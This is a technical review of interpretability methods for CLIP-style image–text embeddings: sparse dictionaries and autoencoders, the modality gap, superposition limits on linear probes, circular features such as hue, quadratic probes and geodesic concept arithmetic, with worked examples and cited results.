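The columns of $D$, the *dictionary*, are unit vectors, and $z$ lists how strongly each direction is active. The dictionary usually has more columns than the embedding has dimensions, so infinitely many choices of $z$ give the same $x$. Sparse coding picks one with few nonzero entries. Researchers fit $D$ to many thousands of embeddings, then try to name each direction by looking at the images or captions that activate it most.

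A dictionary this large suits a model that stores concepts in superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $d$, as Costa, Fel and colleagues point out in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). These directions interfere with each other only slightly, as long as few are active at once.

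Finding the best $z$ normally takes an iterative calculation for each embedding. A sparse autoencoder replaces it with a single pass through a small network:

$$
z=\Pi\big(W^{\top}(x-b_0)+b\big),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b_0.
$$

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_0$ from the embedding.
2. It computes a score for every feature, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant.
3. The function $\Pi$ sets most scores to zero. The ReLU version removes negative scores, and the TopK version keeps only the $k$ largest.
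4. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score.

Training adjusts all the weights to make $\hat x$ close to $x$. The decoder is linear, but step 3 makes the encoder non-linear. The non-linearity matters in the earlier example, where three features lay along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), one was active at a time, and no linear probe could recover the first. With the third direction scaled to length one, the embedding (1, 0) has scores of 1, 0 and 0.71 along the three directions, and (1, 1) has scores of 1, 1 and 1.41. Keeping only the largest score identifies the active feature in both cases.

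ReLU autoencoders usually need a penalty on the total activation to keep the codes sparse. For a single feature with true strength $s$, minimising $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$ over the activation $z$ gives $s-\lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that this shrinkage can hide subtle but important concepts.

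### Words as a dictionary

CLIP offers a way to avoid learning a dictionary, because its text encoder already provides a vector for any word. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, after removing near-duplicates. They list four conditions that together guarantee a sparse description of an image in such terms:

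- images and captions involve few concepts at a time;
- CLIP records these concepts and ignores everything else, such as camera angle or the choice between synonyms;
- the embedding is a linear function of the concepts;
- an image and a caption with the same concepts have the same embedding.

Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that CLIP meets these conditions exactly. The last one clearly fails, since image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the space. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from each image and the average word embedding from each word, and rescales the results to length one. With the words as columns of $C$, it then finds the non-negative weights $w$ that minimise

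$$
\|Cw-x\|^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i.
$$

If the dictionary contained only one word, that word's weight would be its cosine similarity with the image minus $\lambda$, or zero if the similarity was smaller than $\lambda$. Bhalla and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that an image gets between 5 and 20 words. The number of words therefore depends on their choice of $\lambda$ and doesn't measure how many concepts CLIP stores for an image.

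To check linearity, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the joint embedding as a weighted sum of the pictures' separate embeddings. The average weights were 0.48 and 0.45 for ImageNet pictures, and 0.59 and 0.47 for two captions joined into one text. They conclude that the joint embedding is approximately the average of its parts.

The approximation is loose. The fitted sum had a cosine of 0.76 with the real joint embedding for ImageNet and 0.88 for captions, so the parts account for about 58% and 77% of its squared length. Weights just below 0.5 are also a sign that something is missing. If the joint embedding were exactly the sum of the two parts, rescaled to length one, both weights would be above 0.5, because the average of two different vectors of length one is shorter than one. The test also combines whole pictures, so it can't show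 whether "red" and "cube" contribute separate terms.

SpLiCE's descriptions preserve much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, but the embeddings rebuilt from them are often no closer to the originals than embeddings built from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this difference to non-semantic information in CLIP's embeddings. They may be right, but we can't confirm this from zero-shot accuracy, which is unaffected by anything orthogonal to the categories' text vectors. That could include semantic information, such as the direction a head is turned, as well as non-semantic details such as camera noise.

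### Stable and unstable features

A learned dictionary can fit image embeddings better than words do, but a second training run may produce a different dictionary. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of COCO photographs and their captions. They used three contrastive models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and one autoregressive model, AIMv2.

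Five autoencoders trained on SigLIP2, each with 4,096 features, differed only in their random starting points. When the features of every two autoencoders were paired to maximize total cosine similarity, the average similarity was only 0.16. However, the 512 most active features in each run accounted for about 99% of all activation, and their similarity between runs was 0.92. The other 3,584 features can therefore have an average similarity of at most about 0.05, so they have almost nothing in common between runs.

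The most active features, including "red" and "two women", also stayed much the same when the share of images in the training data ranged from one sixth to five sixths. Some unstable features, such as "yaks", also had a clear meaning, but they appeared so rarely that they hardly affected the reconstruction error. A feature found in only one dictionary may therefore still describe something real in the model, but one training run is weak evidence that it does.

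### The modality gap

Image and text embeddings form two separate groups in the shared space, a pattern known as the modality gap. The gap can persist under the contrastive loss because adding the same amount to every image–caption score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, argue that the loss itself creates the gap. They trained two separate encoders on altered copies of the same handwritten digits, starting from identical weights. At a temperature of 0.01, which CLIP's temperature also reaches by the end of training, the two sets of embeddings initially overlapped but separated as soon as training began. Earlier work attributed the gap to differences between images and text or between randomly initialised encoders, but neither was present here. Mager and colleagues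 also fine-tuned CLIP with a modified loss that includes mismatched pairs from the same modality. The gap shrank, retrieval on COCO was as good as with the standard loss, and zero-shot classification was better.

The gap has a strong effect on sparse dictionaries. In all four models, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that almost all activation came from features that fire nearly exclusively for images or nearly exclusively for text. It would be wrong to conclude that the model has separate concepts of a dog for the two modalities. Suppose that, before rescaling, the embeddings are

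- picture of a dog: (1, 0, 1)
- caption about a dog: (1, 0, −1)
- picture of a cat: (0, 1, 1)
- caption about a cat: (0, 1, −1)

The code represents each input as the sum of one vector for the animal and one for the modality. But an autoencoder limited to one feature per input needs a "dog picture" feature and a separate "dog caption" feature. For 1,000 concepts, that takes 2,000 features. With two features allowed per input, 1,002 are enough, one for each concept and one for each modality. A theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Informally, a dictionary with even one word fewer needs twice as many words to describe at least one situation.

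Sparsity can also make a feature fire for only one modality when its direction has little to do with modality. Suppose pictures of dogs score 0.30 along a "dog" direction, captions about dogs score 0.22, everything else scores about 0, and the encoder drops scores below 0.25. The feature then fires only for pictures, although the direction detects dogs in both modalities. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features of this kind, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. When they used each feature's direction to tell images from texts, a substantial number of directions did little better than chance, though those of the most active features tended to do well.

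To find out which image features and text features work together, they define a *Bridge Score* for each pair:

$$
B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\;(d_i\cdot d_j).
$$

The first factor is large if feature $i$ is active in images whose captions activate feature $j$, and the second is the cosine between the two features' directions. An image feature for surfboards, for example, has high scores with a cluster of related text features. Adding $B_{ij}$ over all pairs of features gives the average dot product between the reconstructed embeddings of matching images and captions, so the Bridge Score divides the model's matching score into contributions from pairs of features. But it doesn't compare matching image-caption pairs with mismatched ones, so two features active in nearly every input can have a high score without helping the model choose the right caption.

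The Modality Dominance Score, from Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, seems to lead to the opposite conclusion about CLIP. It averages a feature's share of activation on the image side over $m$ matching pairs:

$$
R_i=\frac1m\sum_{n=1}^{m}\frac{z_{n,i}^{\text{image}}}{z_{n,i}^{\text{image}}+z_{n,i}^{\text{text}}}.
$$

Yan and colleagues call a feature image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average of all features, text-dominant if it is more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise. Most features are cross-modal by this rule, but largely because of how the rule is defined. If the scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, 68% of features would count as cross-modal, even if every feature fired mainly for text.

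The groups still differ in plausible ways. Image-dominant features include repeating patterns and shades of ocean blue, text-dominant features include strong emotion, and cross-modal features include outdoor scenery. When Yan and colleagues removed the image-dominant features from pictures of people, the probability of the original gender label fell from 0.834 to 0.785, while removing random features lowered it to 0.815. For texts, removing text-dominant features lowered the probability from 0.709 to 0.639, while removing random features lowered it to 0.699.

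### Local and global features

Naming a feature after the images that activate it most doesn't establish which part of the image it responds to. A feature labeled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to fur. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) studied this in *Beyond Semantics* with sparse autoencoders trained on the patch vectors in CLIP's last layer rather than on the shared embedding. They cut two overlapping crops from a picture, shifted by one patch, so that most patches had identical content but slightly different surroundings. A feature's *Contextual Dependency Score* measures how much its activation on the shared patches changes between the two crops.

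Most features, which Ro and colleagues call local, stayed in place. The others, which they call global, often moved to different patches. Global features were most active in a few patches with unusually long vectors, which earlier research had linked to information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained new linear probes. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and, for labeling every pixel of a scene, the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

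| CLIP version | ImageNet: original | Without global | Without local | Regions: original | Without global | Without local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% | 25.9% | 26.0% | 11.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% | 26.7% | 26.4% | 13.9% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% | 24.9% | 24.0% | 15.5% |

Local features are clearly needed to label regions, although part of the drop may reflect the size of the group, which contains 17,329 of the 24,576 features in the ViT-B/16. The ImageNet results for the high-resolution model are more surprising, because removing either group improved accuracy. The subtracted part is computed from the patch vectors, so subtracting it can't add information. The ordinary linear probe evidently missed information that was easier to use after a non-linear step.

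### Agreement between models

If sparse features describe the world and not just one encoder, different models should have similar features. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, argue that such shared features explain why separately trained models often place the same inputs close together. In their account, each object has a small set of attributes that is the same for every model. Each model has a direction and a strength for each attribute, and an object's embedding is the sum of its attributes' directions, scaled by their strengths, plus noise. If two objects have four attributes each, all with a strength of 0.5, and share three of them, their embeddings have a cosine of about 0.75 in any model whose directions are nearly perpendicular.

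One study trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of embeddings from language models, text encoders, image encoders and contrastive models. For COCO images and captions, it measured agreement between two models by counting how many of an item's ten nearest neighbors were the same in both. Sparse codes usually agreed more than the original embeddings, particularly between images and text. Most exceptions were small and involved two models of the same modality. The original embeddings of masked autoencoders agreed unusually little with those of other models, and sparse codes removed much of this difference.

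The results are good evidence for shared sparse structure but weaker evidence that the structure is linear. A code that assigned each picture to a few of many clusters could also discard small differences between models, without representing pictures as sums of directions. Merely subtracting each model's average embedding also increased agreement for every pair of models. Bangachev and colleagues didn't compare their sparse codes with a non-linear alternative.

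### Linear codes that are not linearly readable

As the example of three features in two dimensions showed, concepts can add up along fixed directions without being linearly readable. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, complain that researchers routinely confuse the two properties. They compare the number of dimensions needed to recover $k$ active concepts out of $m$:

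$$
\text{non-linear: } k\log\frac mk,\qquad\qquad \text{linear: } \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk.
$$

The first formula comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, and the second from Garg and colleagues. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, the first gives about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery, and the second gives about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical language model has vectors of about 4,000 dimensions, which would be enough for non-linear recovery but not for linear recovery. These figures are rough because both formulas leave out constant factors, which the calculation sets to 1.

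Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and a non-linear activation, such as a ReLU, to linear probes barely increases the number of features they can read from a given number of dimensions. Methods that need far fewer dimensions decode the features jointly, so they can attribute part of one feature's score to the presence of another.

The linear formula also describes a worst case, because it requires accurate readings for every possible set of 100 concepts, including sets whose interference happens to add up. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that if the directions are random and the set of $k$ active features out of $m$ is fixed in advance, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log m$ is enough for linear recovery with high probability. The requirement no longer grows with the square of $k$, but the constants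 are large. By the paper's formula, reading all million concepts to within 0.5, with a 1% risk of failure and no noise, would still take about 15,000 dimensions, which is sufficient but may be more than necessary.

### New combinations of features

Superposition can also make a probe fail on combinations that were missing from its training data. Take three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

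$$
d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad d_3=\big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).
$$

Suppose a model represents three features as unit vectors in a plane, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. Their strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ lie between 0 and 1, at most two features are active at once, and a probe has to detect whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. The three vectors add up to zero, so any linear score that responds to the first feature must also respond to at least one of the others. For example, the score $x_1+x_2/\sqrt3$ equals $z_1-z_3$. If features 1 and 3 never occur together in the training data, this score with a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes on that data. When they do occur together, with independent strengths distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, it misses three quarters of the cases in which $z_1$ is above 0.5.

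The embedding still contains this information. Each pair of features covers a different third of the plane, so only one pair with positive strengths can produce a given embedding. A sparse decoder can find that pair and recover both strengths exactly.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the same idea in simulations with between 50 and 10,000 concepts. When an iterative solver called FISTA computed each input's sparse code from the true dictionary, a classifier on these codes was right on about 97% of new combinations at every size. With a dictionary learned by classical methods instead, accuracy was 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, the learned dictionary did worse than the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

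Replacing the encoder's single pass with FISTA while keeping the autoencoder's dictionary hardly improved the results, because the dictionary's directions were wrong. With 5,000 concepts, even the classically learned directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones. At a smaller scale, with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, the classical method's correlation between recovered and true concepts rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples, and the autoencoders did not catch up.

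Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested only two real models, the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. The tasks don't hold out any combinations of concepts, so these small differences are little evidence about failure on new combinations. They are also no evidence about CLIP, which wasn't tested.

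### Matching pursuit and the case of CLIP

Matching pursuit is a compromise between a single pass and a full iterative solution. It selects the feature with the highest score, subtracts its contribution from the embedding, and scores all the features again on the remainder. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the embedding is (1, 0, 0.5), the sum of the first feature and half of the last. The scores are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0.5, so keeping the top two would wrongly select the second feature. After matching pursuit subtracts the first feature, (0, 0, 0.5) remains, and only the last feature has a positive score.

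Costa and colleagues built this procedure into a sparse autoencoder and trained it on the final-layer vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary Vision Transformer. With the same number of active features, it explained more variance than standard autoencoders on all four models. On CLIP's embeddings of COCO images and captions, it also found many features that fire for both modalities, whereas standard autoencoders again produced mostly features that fire for only one. Single-modality features are therefore at least partly a product of the method. Costa and colleagues suspect that the procedure's first steps remove modality-specific content and leave the shared content for later steps. The procedure is greedy, however, so a wrong choice early on can cause errors in later steps.

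Vompa found a similar improvement on an intermediate layer of CLIP, using photographs of pets and up to 32 active features. A standard TopK autoencoder explained 70% of the variance, and a matching pursuit autoencoder explained 76%. Interference between features in a single linear reading could explain such gains. But each autoencoder also learns its own dictionary, so some of the gain may come from better directions.

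Other evidence suggests that superposition is mild in CLIP-like embeddings, at least among common concepts. In Papadimitriou and colleagues' study, 512 features accounted for 99% of the activation on COCO, while SigLIP2's embeddings have at least 768 dimensions. If those 512 feature directions are linearly independent, a linear map can separate them without error. But COCO shows a limited range of everyday scenes, and a web-scale collection would probably activate many more features.

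For a single probe, the number of features active at once matters more than the size of the dictionary. Suppose an embedding has 512 dimensions and 20 equally strong features are active, out of 15,000 with random directions. The embedding's dot product with one feature's direction is about 1 if that feature is active and 0 if not, plus interference with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/512}$, or 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, a probe for that feature would be wrong on about one image in 175. But reading all 15,000 features this way would produce about 85 false positives per image alongside the 20 real features. If 100 features were active, even the single probe would be wrong on 13% of images.

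It is uncertain how many features are active at once in a real CLIP embedding. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the measurement of superposition as unexplored. SpLiCE's count of 5 to 20 words doesn't answer the question, because the count depends on the sparsity penalty and the words reconstruct the embedding poorly. Larger models may well use more features at once. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), reconstructions from a given number of concepts were consistently less accurate for CLIP's ViT-L/14, which has 768-dimensional embeddings, than for its ViT-B/32, which has 512-dimensional ones.

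## Curved features and structured non-linear methods

Sparse dictionaries describe an embedding as a sum of directions, each active to some degree. Cyclic properties don't vary this way. Hue runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and an object rotated through 360 degrees looks the same as it did at the start. If an encoder gives similar pictures similar embeddings and different pictures different ones, it must place such a property on a closed loop, which can't fit on a straight line.

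### An angle needs two coordinates

The simplest loop is a circle, which stores an angle $\theta$ as $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$. Two linear regressions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, recover the angle exactly. A single axis can't put the angles in order, because any weighted sum of the two coordinates has the form $a\cos(\theta-\varphi)$. This rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other, so nearly every value corresponds to two angles. For angles spread evenly between −180° and 180°, the best linear prediction of $\theta$ has an $R^2$ of only 0.61. A researcher who tries to predict only $\theta$ could mistake this code for a non-linear or incomplete one.

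An angle stored this way is linearly represented, because it stays within a fixed plane, but it isn't a linear feature. Turning from 0° to 90° adds (−1, 1) and turning from 90° to 180° adds (−1, −1), so no single direction corresponds to increasing the angle.

A single axis can rank head turns of less than 90° to either side, because the sine rises steadily from −90° to 90°. The low scores for head turns in CLIP embeddings must therefore have some cause other than the circular nature of angles.

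*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to find circular features for the days of the week and the months of the year in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes three days after Saturday.

Seven days give only seven points, and a ring can be drawn through any seven points arranged around a center. Engels and colleagues report that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the days form a ring. The paper takes nearly 50,000 passages that end in a weekday and substitutes each of the seven days into the same passage. This separates movement around the ring from a shift that the preceding text causes in all seven points at once. A point between Monday and Tuesday may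 result only from such a shift.

### Hue and orientation in vision models

There is little direct evidence of circular features in contrastive image encoders. Hue is the obvious candidate, and a better one than weekdays, because pictures exist of every intermediate hue.

The clearest loop comes from multimodal language models. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) computes a vector for each of 100 hues in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3 by averaging the visual vectors for objects of that hue and subtracting the overall average. The hue vectors form a closed but warped loop, in which the hues that people call green lie close together.

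On a perfect circle, the similarity between two hues would fall steadily until they were opposite each other. In these models it fell over roughly the first 90° and rose again further away. A loop that uses more than two dimensions can do this. With the code

$$
\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta),
$$

the cosine between two hues falls from 1 to −0.56 at a distance of 104° and then climbs back to 0 at 180°. The extra coordinates also give a linear probe more to work with. On a plain circle, no line can separate red and cyan from yellow-green and violet, which is the four-point problem again. Here the third coordinate separates them.

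Savietto and colleagues analysed vectors that had already passed through a learned projection into the language model's input space, so their results don't show that a CLIP embedding contains the same loop. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that hue also follows a rough circle in Stable Diffusion, but that model's encoder learned to reconstruct images, not to match them with captions as CLIP does.

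Studies of color similarity in CLIP disagree. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) summarises a comparison of 16 networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which only CLIP models closely matched people's similarity judgments for 93 colors. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) found that CLIP agreed less with graded human color structure than masked autoencoders did, scoring between 0.53 and 0.56 against 0.67 on pictures of shaded spheres, and about 0.40 against 0.66 on flat patches. All the models had this structure in their early layers, and masked autoencoders preserved it best in later ones. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) reports that the region of similar colors around a hue is stretched, and that its size and direction change from hue to hue. These results are consistent with a warped loop and with many other shapes.

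Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, used the right pair of probes for orientation, one linear regression for the sine of the angle and another for the cosine. They rotated pictures, or a round patch inside a picture, in steps of 1°. On vectors from CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen's own image encoder, the average error was below 3° for every set of images, and usually below 2°.

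These results are weaker evidence for a circular feature than they seem. Each pair of probes was trained and tested on a single scene, with 80% of its rotations used for training. About 96% of the test rotations therefore had a training image 1° away, so copying the angle of the nearest training image would give an average error of about 1°. The probes also take all the patch vectors together as input. For CLIP in LLaVA-1.5, that means 589,824 numbers per picture, with only 288 training pictures. The results show that the patch vectors change in an orderly way as a particular picture turns, but not that the same plane encodes orientation for dogs, trains and lizards. Showing that would require fitting the probes on some objects and testing them on others.

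Linearity can also be a misleading measure when a visual property is cyclic. *Assessing Graphical Perception of Image Embedding Models using Channel Effectiveness* (2024) uses linearity to judge how accurately CLIP embeddings capture six visual properties, including tilt. A bar tilted by 180° looks the same as an upright one, so over the full range of tilts even a perfect embedding would have to curve back to its starting point.

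### Probes that multiply

An MLP probe can read a curved feature, but it can also learn many other things. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) derive a narrower set of non-linear probes from two requirements.

First, a probe family should be stable under a change of coordinates. Suppose two models give identical output scores for every input, and each computes its scores by a linear map from its last hidden vector. Under mild conditions, if one model's hidden vector is $h$, the other's is $Ah+b$, where $A$ is a fixed invertible matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. If a probe can read a property from $h$, some probe of the same family should be able to read it from $Ah+b$. Otherwise, whether the property counts as readable would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

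The family must also be small, meaning that every probe is a weighted sum of functions from one finite list. Lee and Kondor prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, each family that meets both requirements consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes, with their constant term, are the family of degree 1.

With one coordinate, shifting $x^2$ by $b$ gives $x^2-2bx+b^2$, which is still a weighted sum of $x^2$, $x$ and 1. Shifting $\max(0,x)$ gives $\max(0,x-b)$, which has a kink in a different place for every $b$, so no finite list of functions can produce them all as weighted sums. Sine waves have the same problem because rescaling $x$ gives infinitely many new frequencies. With several coordinates, a change of axes can turn $x_1^2$ into $(x_1+x_2)^2$, which contains the product $x_1x_2$, so a family that includes squares must also include products.

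Fewer changes of coordinates apply to CLIP, since separately trained models differ roughly by a rotation. Even if only rotations are allowed, probes on a sphere must still be polynomials, although a family may skip some degrees. This result depends heavily on the requirement of a finite list. An MLP with ten hidden units also has a fixed number of parameters, and its first layer can absorb any change of coordinates, but the theorem excludes it because adding two such networks takes 20 units.

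A full quadratic probe on 512 coordinates has 131,841 coefficients. The rank-1 version has 1,539:

$$
f(h)=(v_1\cdot h+b_1)(v_2\cdot h+b_2)+w\cdot h+c.
$$

A simple quadratic probe multiplies two linear readings and adds an ordinary linear probe. If hues are arranged on a circle, it can separate red and cyan from the two hues halfway between them by computing $\cos2\theta$, because $\cos^2\theta-\sin^2\theta=(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)(\cos\theta-\sin\theta)$. It can also compute an exclusive-or with a single product. A person can inspect the probe because it has only three directions to name and one product to interpret.

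Lee and Kondor tested this probe on subject–verb agreement in three small language models from the Pythia family. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores. A second probe then predicted from these scores whether the two words agreed in number. The table gives its AUC.

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
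|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic probe fit its training data almost perfectly but did clearly worse on new pairs, so restricting the probe to one product prevents a good deal of overfitting.

The gain in accuracy reveals little about the models. Agreement is a product by definition, since it holds if both words are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb from different sentences to avoid giving away which words belonged to the same sentence. The model never processed the two words together, so it can't have computed whether they agree, and the probe did so instead. The experiment's only finding about Pythia is that each word's grammatical number is readable, which the linear probes had already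 shown.

For image–text models, the idea is most promising when the property being sought is a match between two things. The learned matrix that repaired CLIP's binding errors on familiar pairs is a sum of such products, each with one factor from the image and one from the caption.

### Adding concepts on a curved surface

Additive factorisation treats embeddings as points in a flat space, but CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere, and the sum of two points on a sphere is generally not on its surface. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) replaces the flat averages with a geodesic decomposition. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points along a surface, such as the route of a long-distance flight.

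1. Find the *intrinsic mean* $\mu$, the point on the sphere whose average squared distance to the embeddings, measured along the surface, is smallest.
2. Turn each embedding $u$ into an arrow in the *tangent space*, the flat space that touches the sphere at $\mu$. The arrow points in the direction in which one would set out from $\mu$ to reach $u$, and its length is the angle $\theta$ between them:

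$$
\operatorname{Log}_\mu(u)=\theta\,\frac{u-\cos\theta\;\mu}{\sin\theta}.
$$

3. Average the arrows for each attribute–object pair. Photographs that CLIP itself considers a better match for their caption get more weight. The arrow for "red" is then the average over all pairs that contain "red".
4. Add the arrow for "red" to the arrow for "cube" and map the sum $v$ back onto the sphere:

$$
\operatorname{Exp}_\mu(v)=\cos\lVert v\rVert\;\mu+\sin\lVert v\rVert\;\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.
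$$

In a flat space, steps 2 and 4 reduce to subtracting and adding the mean, and the procedure becomes the one Trager and colleagues used for captions. Berasi and colleagues conclude that flat sums are good enough for text embeddings but not for images. With CLIP's image embeddings, their method recognised attribute–object pairs better than flat averaging did. It helped particularly with group robustness, which is accuracy on groups of pictures that break a misleading pattern, such as waterbirds on land.

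The correction is small for CLIP. Step 2 stretches the part of an embedding perpendicular to $\mu$ by a factor of $\theta/\sin\theta$. According to the supplement to *Not Only Text* (2025), image embeddings from CLIP's ViT-L/14 lie on average 0.49 radians from the mean direction for the UT Zappos shoe images and 0.78 for MIT-States. These angles give stretches of about 4% and 11%.

Mapping embeddings to the tangent space also does not undo the rescaling to length one. In the earlier example, where "red" and "ball" each add 1 to a coordinate before rescaling, the interaction terms make up 1.6% of the variance on the sphere and 1.7% in the tangent space. Dividing each embedding by its first coordinate would remove these terms. Geodesic decomposition instead tests whether concepts combine by adding tangent vectors whose lengths are angles.

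Geometry matters more in MERU, an image–text model with hyperbolic embeddings. Hyperbolic space curves the opposite way to a sphere and has ever more room further from its origin, which suits hierarchies, with general concepts near the origin and specific ones further out. The supplement gives these accuracies for MERU:

| Vectors for the pairs | UT Zappos: attribute | UT Zappos: object | UT Zappos: unseen pair | MIT-States: attribute | MIT-States: object | MIT-States: unseen pair |
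|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 17.4% | 26.7% | 16.0% | 17.7% | 34.4% | 27.0% |
| Flat averages of images | 13.8% | 40.7% | 21.8% | 13.7% | 26.7% | 19.1% |
| Geodesic averages of images | 22.9% | 49.7% | 40.3% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 25.3% |

Geodesic averages beat flat ones in every column, but they don't always beat plain captions. The same is true of CLIP. On unseen pairs, using geodesic averages instead of plain captions raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 55.9% on UT Zappos but lowered it from 45.3% to 36.1% on MIT-States.

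Computing the arrows for all of MIT-States takes 0.85 seconds, compared with 0.15 for flat averaging, so the extra computation is trivial. The main requirement is a set of photographs with attribute and object labels. The arrows are as easy to interpret as flat concept vectors. For example, lengthening the arrow for "burnt" made an image generator draw a more thoroughly burnt pizza. They also pick up the same chance associations in the data. The sum for "tiger" and "horse" produced something like a zebra, and the arrow for "inflated" also produced round objects.

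*Compositionality with Primitives* extends the method to the hyperbolic models MERU and HyCoCLIP and to DINOv2, which it treats as flat. Instead of building a vector for every pair (step 4), it compares an image with the attribute and the object separately and adds the two scores. This was enough to recognise unseen pairs, and it improved results when every combination of attribute and object was a candidate. Hyperbolic models benefited from a version in which each concept's vector is the intrinsic mean of the embeddings of images that show it, while vectors in the tangent space were sufficient for flat and spherical models.

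On the sphere, the score with these means is $x\cdot\mu_{red}+x\cdot\mu_{cube}$, a weighted sum of the image embedding's coordinates. The score from the recombined pair in step 4 is also a dot product with the image embedding. The curved geometry thus affects how one computes the weights, but the classifier remains linear.

A concept can also occupy a whole subspace instead of a single direction. *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) learns a subspace for each part of speech in CLIP's tangent space, using about 141,000 words from the WordNet dictionary. The adjective subspace contains the directions in which adjectives vary strongly and nouns, verbs and adverbs vary little. Removing it from a prompt with a painter's name led an image generator to draw the painter instead of imitating the paintings. Zero-shot classification was more accurate within the learned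 subspaces than with the full embedding on 14 of 15 datasets. Part of the benefit is easier interpretation, because no single direction could represent appearance in general.

### Two shells away from the origin

CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere partly because the model's last step rescales them to length one. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined the 512 coordinates of CLIP's ViT-B/32 before that step, using COCO photographs and captions. Images and texts form two separate shells, neither centered on the origin. A linear classifier can tell images from texts without error using only two of the coordinates. The shells are ellipsoids because the embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and they are tilted because the coordinates are correlated.

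Image embeddings lie in a thin shell around their mean, at an average distance of 7.59 with a standard deviation of about 6% of that. This shell isn't necessarily a curved feature, because high-dimensional data tend to form thin shells whether or not any concept follows a curve. For 512 independent, normally distributed coordinates, for example, the standard deviation would be about 3% of the average distance.

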